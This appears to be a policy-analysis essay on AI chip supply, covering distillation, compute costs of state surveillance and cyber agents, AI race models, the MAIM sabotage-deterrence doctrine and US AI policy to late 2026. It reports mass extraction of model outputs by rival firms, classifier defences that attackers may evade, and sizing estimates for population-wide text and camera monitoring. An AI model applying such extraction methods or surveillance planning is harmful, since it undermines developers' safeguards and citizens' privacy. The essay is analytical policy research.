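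Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation is equivalent to giving a laboratory several times its compute across a broad range of skills, and more if it cares about only a few. The Institute for Progress's figures imply a similar benefit, because they have distillation recovering half of a lead worth four doublings of compute, which is equivalent to having four times the compute. But both estimates rely on DeepSeek's R1 experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Epoch doubts that distillation saves enough compute to close a tenfold gap.

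Some developers think people overrate distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes that his company, Zyphra, uses distillation, but that the data mostly serve as a starting point and the real gains come from reinforcement learning. If so, a laboratory still needs many chips after it has copied what it can. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the benefits vary widely and are largest in areas where the copying laboratory has not yet built its own training process.

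American companies are also trying to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use classifiers to detect extraction attempts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the harvested data by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk points out that when a model writes software, the customer has to see the code and most of the model's actions, so a rival can still train on those without the reasoning.

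A state that only wants to use AI can avoid most of the computing power that training requires. Most Chinese developers publish their best models for anyone to download, so a police ministry can start with a capable model that someone else has paid to train. It then needs computing power only to run the model.

### Reading a population's messages

Suppose a government wanted a language model to read 5,000 tokens a day for each of 1.4 billion people. That many tokens is about 3,700 English words, more than most people write in a day. The model would have to read 7 trillion tokens a day in total, which would take about 4.2 × 10²³ operations. A set of 16,000 H100s could do this, and renting them would cost about $280 million a year. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 950 delivers roughly half the performance of an H100, so about 32,000 of those could do the same work.

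AI use in China reached about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, according to Global Times, so using AI to read the whole population's text would add 1.4%. Zhipu says one of its models processed 62 trillion tokens on 100,000 Chinese-made chips during a trial before its formal release. That is almost nine days of the population's text.

The estimate changes in proportion to its inputs. A model ten times as large would need 160,000 H100s, and one that reasoned at length about each message would need even more. A sensible agency would use a small model for the first pass. If a model with 1 billion parameters read everything and passed 1% of it to the original model, about 700 H100s would be enough for all of China. Censorship filters on social media can work the same way. Propaganda needs even less computing power, since a handful of chips could write a million short posts a day.

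A shortage of staff may limit the system more than a shortage of chips. If it flagged one person in a thousand each day, police would have 1.4 million alerts to investigate. They could use another model to sort the alerts, but officers would still have to follow up in person. Encryption is another obstacle that more computing power does not remove.

### Watching cameras

Video takes much more compute than text. Suppose a country has 500 million cameras and each frame becomes 300 tokens. The 30-billion-parameter model would need about 30 million H100s to process one frame a second from each camera. At one frame a minute, it would need 500,000, which is more than a quarter of the H100 equivalents in China.

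The best-known published estimate, by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, is for the United States. He assumes 100 million cameras, one frame per camera every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and a price of 10 cents per million tokens, which comes to about $30 billion a year. His arithmetic is correct, and the price is realistic, since the 30-billion-parameter model takes about 200 seconds on one H100 to process a million tokens, which costs 11 cents at $2 an hour. His scheme would need about 2 million H100s, slightly more than OpenAI's whole fleet.

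Dwarkesh's estimate leaves out the cost of sending footage from millions of separate owners to a data centre, which could be large. In other respects, it is probably too high. Using 300 tokens a frame would cut the cost to about $9 billion a year, though a model would then miss more detail. Many cameras film an empty corridor for most of the day. If simple motion detection also removed nine frames in ten, the cost would fall below $1 billion a year.

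An agency can use even less computing power by analysing footage only when it has a question. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, Schneier (2026) says the new development is that people can ask an AI about footage in ordinary language. To find where a man with a red suitcase went, for example, a model might search a day of video from 1,000 cameras at one frame per second. That would take about 1,400 H100-hours and cost under $3,000. A city police force could afford this for a serious case, but not for every bicycle theft.

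Recognising faces is a much narrower job and needs a much smaller model. If finding and encoding one face takes 20 billion operations, about a nine-hundredth of what the language model uses on a frame, half a billion cameras each processing a face every second would need the equivalent of 33,000 H100s. In practice, a cheap processor in or near the camera can do much of this work, so it need not use data-centre chips. Comparing each face with a watch-list of a million people adds little computation. Comparing it with all 1.4 billion Chinese citizens one by one would take over 2 million H100s, so designers use search indexes that check only the likely matches.

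### Cyber agents

A cyber agent is a model that carries out a task, such as finding a weakness in a network, by running commands and reading the results. Suppose each agent is a large model with 100 billion active parameters and processes 10 million tokens an hour. A thousand of them running continuously would need about 1,900 H100s, fewer than the Indonesian company Indosat would get from its $100 million purchase.

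The quality of the model is a more serious limit. A thousand mediocre agents may fail to break into a system that one good agent can, and good agents come from frontier training. A joint American and British assessment found the Chinese model Kimi K3 significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the newest American models, according to Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026). So although cyber operations need little computing power to run, they depend on the kind of training that needs the most, or on access to somebody else's model. Distillation may help more with cyber operations than with other uses, since finding and exploiting flaws is largely writing software, the area in which ChinaTalk thinks Chinese laboratories have copied most.

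### Everyday use

Everyday use of AI across the economy needs far more compute than reading messages does. Processing 500 trillion tokens a day on the 30-billion-parameter model would take about 1.2 million H100s. Chinese officials put the country's AI computing capacity at 2.4 million petaflops at the end of June 2026, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). If they measure it at 16-bit precision, that is about 2.4 million H100s, and everyday use would take up about half of them.

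That is probably too high, because AI agents repeatedly send a model the same long instructions and documents, and a provider can store part of the earlier work instead of repeating it. Many services also run on smaller models. CGTN (2026) gives a national total of 140 trillion tokens a day for March 2026. Under the same assumptions, that would require 320,000 H100s, which is within the range that Nick Corvino calculated for ChinaTalk from workloads.

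The growth is harder to dispute. TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025) puts daily use at just over 30 trillion tokens at the end of June 2025, so it rose about 17-fold in a year. More than half of that increase came between March and June 2026. Part of it may reflect a change in what officials count, but agents are a plausible cause, since they read and re-read far more text than a person chatting does. Censoring all this traffic would take little extra computing power. A filter with 1 billion parameters that checked every token would need about 39,000 H100s, 3% of what the services themselves use.

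### What a small supply already covers

Population greatly affects how much computing power some of these uses need, but not others. The table applies the same assumptions to China and to a country of 10 million people with the same number of cameras and amount of AI use per person.

| Use | H100s needed, China | H100s needed, country of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Training a Grok 4-sized model in 145 days | 100,000 | 100,000 |
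| Everyday AI use at China's June 2026 rate | 1.2 million | 8,300 |
| Reading everyone's text | 16,000 | 120 |
| Recognising faces on every camera | 33,000 | 240 |
| Describing one frame a minute from every camera | 500,000 | 3,600 |
| Describing one frame a second from every camera | 30 million | 210,000 |
| Running 1,000 cyber agents | 1,900 | 1,900 |

A small state could rent enough chips to have AI read its citizens' messages for about $2 million a year. Training a frontier model would cost it as much as it would cost China, not counting experiments.

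Falling costs will make more kinds of surveillance affordable. Dwarkesh says that a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper every year, which would cut his $30 billion figure to $300 million in two years. Better chips would explain little of this fall, since AI chips become only about 30% more cost-effective a year, according to Epoch AI. If the rest comes mainly from smaller models and better software, as it would have to, describing one frame per second from every Chinese camera would need about 4 million H100s after one year and 500,000 after two. Costs may fall more slowly or less steadily. Demand from the leading laboratories has helped push up the hourly price of AI chips by about 30% in 2026.

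A task such as reading messages stays the same size, so it needs less compute as models become more efficient. Frontier training needs more, because a state that wants a leading model has to match rivals who keep increasing their own compute. Everyday use also needs more in total, because people find more to do with AI as it gets cheaper. A shortage of chips therefore limits frontier AI and its spread through the economy much more than it limits text monitoring, face recognition or censorship. Even states with few chips can run those control tools, so their presence in a country is very weak evidence of how many chips it has.

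## Why a large chip supply might change what a state wants from AI

Almost any state has enough chips for control tools, but it is less clear why a state with millions of chips would use the extra ones for general AI. Having plenty of chips may make general AI worth attempting, or a shortage may push other states into uses that need fewer. The choice may instead come from rivalry between states, a regime's need to control its own population, or what leaders already believe about general AI. If so, a state's chip supply has little effect on what it wants from AI, though it still limits what the state can do.

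### Abundance

A large chip supply might change what a state wants from AI because each additional chip is worth less to it. A state puts its first hundred thousand chips to their most valuable uses, and its third million to uses it could do without. At some point, it gives up very little by moving a million chips to a long shot.

Clancy and Naugle build a version of this idea into their model of national AI power. In it, most countries can easily automate routine tasks, while AI that directs a whole national economy may be beyond any country's resources. More chips, electricity and skilled workers expand what a country can do with AI, so a project that is practical for one country may be doubtful or impossible for another. They offer this as a hypothesis and have not yet turned the model into a simulation.

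A small calculation shows how the argument works. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a state has C million H100e. If it puts x million of them into applied uses, meaning control tools and diffusion, it gets back 10·ln(1 + x/0.1) units of value. The logarithm makes each extra chip worth less than the one before. A general-AI programme needs 1 million H100e, succeeds with probability 0.3 and pays a prize B if it succeeds. The programme is worth starting if 0.3 × B is more than the applied value the state gives up:

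10·ln(1 + C/0.1) − 10·ln(1 + (C − 1)/0.1)

| Supply (million H100e) | Applied value, all chips | Applied value, 1 million fewer | Value given up | Prize needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.34 | 30.45 | 3.89 | about 13 |
| 1.2 | 25.65 | 10.99 | 14.66 | about 49 |
| 0.5 | 17.92 | – | – | programme unavailable |

The best-supplied state gives up 11% of its applied value to run the programme, and the middle one gives up 57%. A large supply therefore makes the programme worth starting at a lower value or chance of success, but leaders still have to believe that success is valuable and likely enough. Leaders with 3 million H100e who value success at 10 should not start, because the programme returns only 3 on average, less than the state gives up. Leaders with 1.2 million who value it at 60 should start, even though they lose more than half of their applied value. If success is worth 50, the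 first state needs to think the chance of success is above 8%, and the second needs to think it is above 29%.

The result depends heavily on diminishing returns to chips in applied use. If every chip there returned the same amount, giving up a million would sacrifice the same benefit whatever the total, and a larger supply would matter only for getting over the 1 million threshold. Diminishing returns are plausible for control tools, which need few chips, but less plausible for everyday use, which is still growing quickly. A state that mainly wants to spread AI through its economy may therefore never feel that it has chips to spare.

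The model also treats general AI as one programme of known size with one prize at the end. CNAS's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) rejects that view and describes AI as a long-term, society-wide effort without a clear endpoint. Nobody knows how many chips general AI would take, and *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) had already discussed how anyone could tell that AGI was one "Manhattan Project" away. The calculation leaves out rivals, rented chips, the risk of disaster and the useful products that might come from a failed programme. It also assumes that a government decides, although companies own most of the chips and pursue their own profits.

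If a large chip supply leads states to pursue general AI, a state that acquires a million chips for some other reason, such as renting them to foreign companies, should begin funding general AI within a few years, even if its leaders had shown no interest before. If several such states instead keep renting out their chips and running ordinary services, the explanation is probably wrong.

### Scarcity

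The scarcity and abundance accounts differ on what leaders with few chips want. In the abundance account, these leaders don't pursue general AI because they would have to give up too much else. In the scarcity account, they want general AI but lack the chips to pursue it, so they settle for less. In the calculation above, a state with 0.5 million H100e cannot start the programme however much it values general AI, but it can still download a free model and use it in police stations and factories.

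Beijing's limits on H200 purchases are a problem for this account, because a government that badly wanted chips for general AI would be expected to take them. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the technology executive Alvin Graylin concludes that Beijing is slowing its own laboratories. Beijing may have accepted a shortage now to build an industry that can end it later, and Graylin does describe a long-term plan to sell complete Chinese systems, including chips, abroad. Even so, the shortage cannot fully explain Beijing's other choices, because Beijing partly chose the shortage itself.

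Scarcity also explains surveillance better than it explains diffusion. Diffusion is one of the uses of AI that needs the most chips, though people often say that a lack of chips pushed China towards it. Smaller, more efficient models need fewer chips, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. They also weaken the claim that scarcity leads to diffusion, because a laboratory can use the same savings to stay near the frontier. Graylin credits DeepSeek's efficiency gains to its constraints, for example, yet DeepSeek's founder still talks about AGI.

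If this account is right, a state whose chip supply falls will move chips and money from general AI to uses that need fewer chips, then move them back when supply recovers. Export controls could provide a test. The account is wrong if a state responds to a cut by keeping its frontier laboratories supplied and rationing chips for everyone else.

### Rivalry

A state may also pursue general AI because it fears that a rival will get there first. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither competed. *Against racing to AGI* describes how supporters of racing see the choice between racing and going slowly in these terms, then disputes their view. It concludes that racing is not in a state's own interest, because racing makes the other side more likely to race and a state that hurries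 gives up some safety. RAND's study of the same dilemma allows that Washington and Beijing might both accelerate out of fear, or might both decide that the risks outweigh the advantage of being first.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known mathematical model of such a race. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

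A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means that ability matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one where no team knows any capabilities, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that event it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

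s = µ/(e·n)

and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e·n). Once µ reaches e·n, every team chooses complete safety.

In a second version each team knows its own capability, x, and chooses s = x/(e·n − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. In a third, every team knows every capability. The leader's safety then equals its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to 1, because at that level the second team no longer gains by taking more risk to catch up. With µ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

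| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and so does a higher µ. More teams usually make it more dangerous. But when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, extra teams make it safer, because a team with low capability is less likely to win. Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

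*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models a race between teams and describes a team's capability as the speed that its talent, money and other resources allow. Chips would be one of those resources. On that reading, the better-supplied team is more careful, and the danger is greatest when two rivals have nearly equal supplies. But every team in the model is already trying to build the AI and can't stay out or use its resources for something else. The model can therefore be used to explain how states might behave once they are racing, but not why they started.

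Its assumption that a disaster hurts everyone equally, noted in the Windfall Clause paper, is also open to challenge. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that developers who skip safety procedures bear the risk themselves, and makes the outcome depend on how many rounds of development remain. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in a thread headed *AI arms race*, objected that developers need some safety for their systems to work at all, which would limit corner-cutting.

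Later models differ on whether a large enough danger would stop the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that it may not, because when the winner gains a big advantage, the fear of coming second outweighs the value of waiting, however large the shared catastrophe would be. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

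Graylin thinks the prisoner's dilemma is largely the wrong game for describing AI competition, though he still applies it to national security. For the commercial contest he prefers the stag hunt, in which two hunters must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. He sees the United States as chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself, while China catches hares by putting existing AI to work. The comparison captures the difference in emphasis but exaggerates the American risk. A lone stag hunter catches nothing, whereas American laboratories sell the models they build on the way to superintelligence. It also isn't obvious that building superintelligence requires two countries to cooperate.

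If Graylin is right about China, though, the main weakness of the rivalry account is that it doesn't explain China's behavior. China faces a rival at least as strong as America's, so fear of losing should have pushed it into the same race. Talk of a race is also poor evidence that one exists. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that officials and companies use such talk to argue against regulation. It adds that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so racing would gain only a short lead. Leaders who haven't accepted this as a reason not to race may race anyway.

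If rivalry drives what a state wants from AI, the state will put more resources into general AI after a rival makes a visible advance, even if its own chip supply has not changed, and will cut back if the rival does. A state that ignored its rival's advances and changed course only when its own chip supply changed would be evidence against this explanation.

### The threat of sabotage

Rivalry might also hold states back. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states will deter each other from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

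Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. A state with sole control of superintelligence might develop weapons that defeat even a nuclear deterrent. Its rivals could not rely on promises of peaceful use, so they would threaten to disable any project that came close to superintelligence. They can carry out this threat because frontier data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. States that expect such attacks would then avoid open bids for dominance. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on stopping the project before it succeeds.

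If this is right, a large chip supply has a drawback that the allocation model leaves out. It gives a state enough computing power for general AI but also makes that state a target, possibly by mistake. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that Washington might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was close to superintelligence and attack, when Beijing was only preparing a national cloud service. Observers could also miss a real advance that needed few chips. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, and its developers credited better algorithms for part of its success.

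The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of superintelligence, thinks MAIM would fail as it stands. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. A rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, and others must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The threatening state must have both the means and the will to act. The threatened harm must outweigh what the rival would gain by crossing the line, and the rival must respond to such incentives.

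Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line. MIRI objects that AI takes over research gradually, so there may be no clear moment to act, and little time may be left once a rival has fully automated it. MIRI also expects sabotage to delay a project without ending it, since developers can return to an earlier saved version of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A delay matters little to a state that expects to win permanent dominance. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip production or the concentration of compute, which would give states a reason to threaten each other over chip supply itself.

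Another objection, from RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, is that a state which halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage is useful even if the state carries on, because it would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would reveal its intentions by doing so. They say that most projections put months or years between automated research and superintelligence, which would give rivals enough time to act. They also argue that red lines need not be exact, since vague American threats seem to have deterred large cyberattacks on the power grid.

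They think much of the criticism applies to any race for superintelligence. They are right that poor information would be dangerous without MAIM, but a policy of sabotaging suspicious projects gives a state one more way to act on a mistake. Two more recent RAND proposals rely less on threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds mutual restraint and reassurance.

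MIRI asks why states, beyond imposing export controls, don't already threaten or sabotage each other's AI projects. A likely reason is that most leaders do not yet see superintelligence as close or decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet regard building it as a grave escalation. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) can't deter anyone until leaders on both sides take the prospect of superintelligence seriously, so for now it depends more on what leaders believe than on chip supply.

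### Domestic control

A government that fears its own citizens has reason to buy surveillance tools whether or not chips are plentiful. The best argument that fear drives these purchases is that the tools cost little to run. Nearly every state can afford them, so something other than cost must explain why only some states buy them, and fear of unrest is an obvious candidate. Researchers can test this link directly in China, using local records of protests and police purchases.

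A large state needs only a small part of its compute to control its population. Reading all of China's text and recognising faces on every camera would together take less than 3% of the H100 equivalents inside the country. Unless officials want a language model to describe the footage from every camera, they have to find other uses for nearly all the rest.

A regime's need for control could also make it more or less willing to pursue general AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang raise the prospect of superintelligence keeping "an unshakable totalitarian regime" in power, which some rulers might find attractive. Others might fear a system that their own officials cannot supervise. Graylin calls China's AI industry one of the most heavily regulated in the world and says the government reviews models before their public release. This suggests that Beijing is cautious about what AI tells the public,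 but gives little indication of whether it would welcome a more capable system under its own control.

This explanation therefore gives a clear prediction only for control tools. Spending on them should rise with unrest and vary with the type of regime, but it should change little when a state suddenly gains chips. If police purchases of these tools jump whenever chips become plentiful, with no new threat to the government, supply matters more than this explanation implies.

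### Belief

Causation may run the other way, with states and companies acquiring chips because they already believe in general AI. Graylin argues that this happened in the United States. Many people in Washington expect the first country to reach AGI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could be permanent. He thinks this belief drives hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and the export controls on China. Belief could matter so much because, in the allocation model, a state that values AGI highly enough will start pursuing it with 1.2 million H100e, while a state that doesn't will not start even with 3 million.

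Investment in chips can also influence what a government believes about AGI. A company that has spent billions on chips has a strong incentive to tell the government that AGI is near and that the country must not fall behind. Graylin says that the loudest supporters of the decisive-advantage theory are AI laboratories and their investors, who want lighter regulation and more public money. Some of the demand for chips is unrelated to AGI, since a company can buy them to serve its existing users or to rent them out.

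Belief is also hard to measure, because an official may claim it to win a budget, so the order of events is better evidence than what officials say. If belief comes first, private memos, early research funding and internal forecasts should show a commitment to general AI before the large chip orders, and convinced leaders should seek chips even if they start with few. A change of leadership could then change a state's aims while its chip supply stayed the same. This explanation is wrong if official interest in general AI regularly appears only after the chips have arrived.

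### Five predictions

A state's goals for AI may have more than one cause. For example, its leaders might adopt general AI as a goal because they believe in it, then keep pursuing it because chips are plentiful. Changes over time should help separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | States that gain a large supply for other reasons begin funding general AI afterwards | They keep the chips on ordinary services or rent them out |
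| Scarcity | A cut in supply moves effort from general AI to uses that need fewer chips, and a recovery reverses the move | The state protects its frontier laboratories and rations other users |
| Rivalry | Effort on general AI rises after a rival's advance and eases when the rival slows, with supply unchanged | Effort follows the state's own supply and ignores the rival |
| Domestic control | Spending on control tools follows unrest and regime type, whatever the supply | Spending jumps when chips become plentiful, with no new threat |
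| Belief | Commitment to general AI comes before large chip orders, and new leaders can change it without any change in supply | Official interest regularly appears only after the chips arrive |

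## The United States: stated aims, spending and the government's hold on private laboratories

If plentiful chips lead a government to pursue general AI, the effect should appear first in the United States, whose companies hold most of the world's supply. Presidents Biden and Trump have issued many AI orders and plans since 2024, but none of the main documents sets up a programme to build general AI. They mostly make it easier for companies to develop AI and direct agencies to use the companies' products.

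### What the documents order

Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 directed the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster. It left private American laboratories to build the models but treated them as a national asset, telling spy agencies to help protect them from foreign theft. It also assigned a Commerce Department institute to test new models for dangerous abilities, if their developers agreed. A companion framework ruled out some uses, such as removing humans from the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

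Trump changed the emphasis within days of taking office. His January 2025 order (White House, 2025) makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It also commissioned the AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose proposals range from faster permits for data centres to wider use of AI in the civil service and the military. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a later White House summary, describes the plan as a call to remove onerous regulations. The plan also includes a less noticed proposal for the Pentagon to sign agreements with cloud companies guaranteeing it priority access to computing power in a national emergency, which would give the government a claim on private chips without the cost of owning them.

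The Genesis Mission of November 2025 comes closest to a state AI programme, and Trump compared it with the Manhattan Project in the order that launched it. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), the Secretary of Energy is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data in a "closed-loop" platform, where an AI system proposes an experiment, laboratory equipment runs it, and the result helps the system choose the next one. The order's opening, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, refers to a race for dominance in AI, but the order itself calls for using AI in science, a form of diffusion. Some of that work may also help developers of general AI, though the mission doesn't depend on achieving general AI.

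Two further orders deal with the companies directly. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), signed that December, Trump accused Biden of trying to "paralyze this industry" and set out to replace a patchwork of state AI laws with one national policy. The June 2026 order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, again rejects "overly burdensome regulation" but also gives intelligence officials a new role. According to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA) will use a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models, and companies can ask in advance whether a model in development is likely to qualify. The early access that the order encourages is voluntary, so officials cannot use it to stop a release.

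On 29 September 2026 Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), the White House order that renamed AI. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports the order's argument that frontier systems have outgrown the old name. The new name is weak evidence that the government's aims have changed. On the same day Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as a pact to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce these promises.

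Five days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* quotes Clayton telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". The force has 120 days to review risks and opportunities, examine how companies report breaches and hacks, and recommend what the federal government should do, but it has no mandate to build anything. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, religious organisations and AI companies among the groups it is to consult.

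| Document | Funds general AI? | Removes obstacles for companies? | Directs agencies to use or examine AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security memorandum, October 2024 | No | Protects them from foreign theft | Yes, with limits on some uses |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No | Yes, its main purpose | Yes |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | No, AI for science | Not its purpose | Yes, in the national laboratories |
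| National framework order, December 2025 | No | Yes | Not its purpose |
| Early-access order, June 2026 | No | Keeps the scheme voluntary | Yes, by testing new models |
| "Super Intelligence" order, September 2026 | No | No | Changes only the name they use |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | Relies on self-policing | No |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | No | Depends on its report | Coordinates them |

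If the 120 days run from the announcement, Clayton's report is due around 1 February 2027. The Pentagon committee that Congress told to forecast the path to AGI must report by 31 January. The government could therefore adopt AGI as its own aim within months, and a funding request would be the first sign that it had.

### The money

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware after the companies' first-quarter results. That is almost $2 billion a day and 77% more than in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans.

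Federal AI spending is hard to add up because agencies define AI differently and much intelligence spending is secret, but the published amounts are far smaller than what the four companies spend. Civilian agencies have put roughly $3 billion a year into AI research in recent years, which the companies spend in a day and a half. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, or about a week of the companies' spending, and most of that was for drones and other vehicles. Even if secret budgets were ten times the Pentagon's figure, they would be less than a fifth of the companies' annual total.

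The comparison exaggerates how much America spends on general AI. Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses, and some of the chips are for ordinary services. But even if only a tenth of the $725 billion went towards general AI, that would be more than four times the public figures for civilian research and military autonomy combined, neither of which is a general-AI budget.

The gap is similar for the Energy Department's computers. El Capitan, which the department uses mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, has 44,544 AMD processors, each about as fast as an H100 on 8-bit arithmetic. It has less than 3% of the computing power of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. In October 2025 the department announced a much larger machine, Solstice, with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, equivalent to around 250,000 H100s. At full capacity, Solstice could train a model the size of Grok 4 in about two months.

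The government is on course to own enough chips for a training run that would have been at the frontier in 2025. It would still lack the laboratories' researchers and the computing power for their experiments. It intends to use the chips for Genesis and other science, which suggests that the lack of a state programme is partly a choice.

### Is the pursuit corporate or governmental?

The spending supports the view that American general AI is a corporate project. Companies set the goal, raise the money, hire the staff and decide when to train models. Officials have asked for forecasts and early access.

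The federal government helps American laboratories stay ahead by speeding up permits, fighting state-level regulation and restricting chip sales to China. A government that wanted general AI and trusted its companies to build it might adopt these policies, because paying for a second programme would be wasteful. So might a government that only wanted growth and had no interest in general AI. The documents don't show which motive applies, because "dominance" could refer to either aim.

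Some leaders of private technology companies also advise the government. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, commissioned Project Meridian, a panel to advise the Pentagon on future military technology. Its leaders include Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX trains frontier models, and Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). Three watchdog groups sued in November, alleging that the panel breaks the law on open meetings and balanced membership. Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the Pentagon to preserve the panel's records but has yet to decide the case. If the groups are right, people with products to sell are helping to set the state's aims out of public view.

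A clearer test would be whether the government used its powers to make a company build general AI. In February 2026 it nearly used them on Anthropic, but for a different purpose.

### How the Pentagon gets models it did not build

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, a figure confirmed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon set the same ceiling for Google, OpenAI and xAI. Together the ceilings total $800 million, which the four big technology companies spend in under ten hours. The Pentagon also need not spend the full amount. When it signed OpenAI's agreement in June 2025, it committed just under $2 million. Contracts of this size buy access to models but are far too small to steer what a laboratory develops.

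According to the court's order, defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In 2025 the company added Claude Gov, a version for national security users, who reach it through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for a top-secret facility clearance before it could support classified projects. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it for operations.

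Once the model is installed on a government system, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. The government therefore has a model that took enormous effort to train, and needs only enough chips to run it. But Anthropic cannot update Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which the government does not get with the old one, so an agency that wants to stay at the frontier must keep dealing with a developer of frontier models.

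### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for permission for "all lawful uses" of Claude on its internal AI platform, GenAI.mil. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

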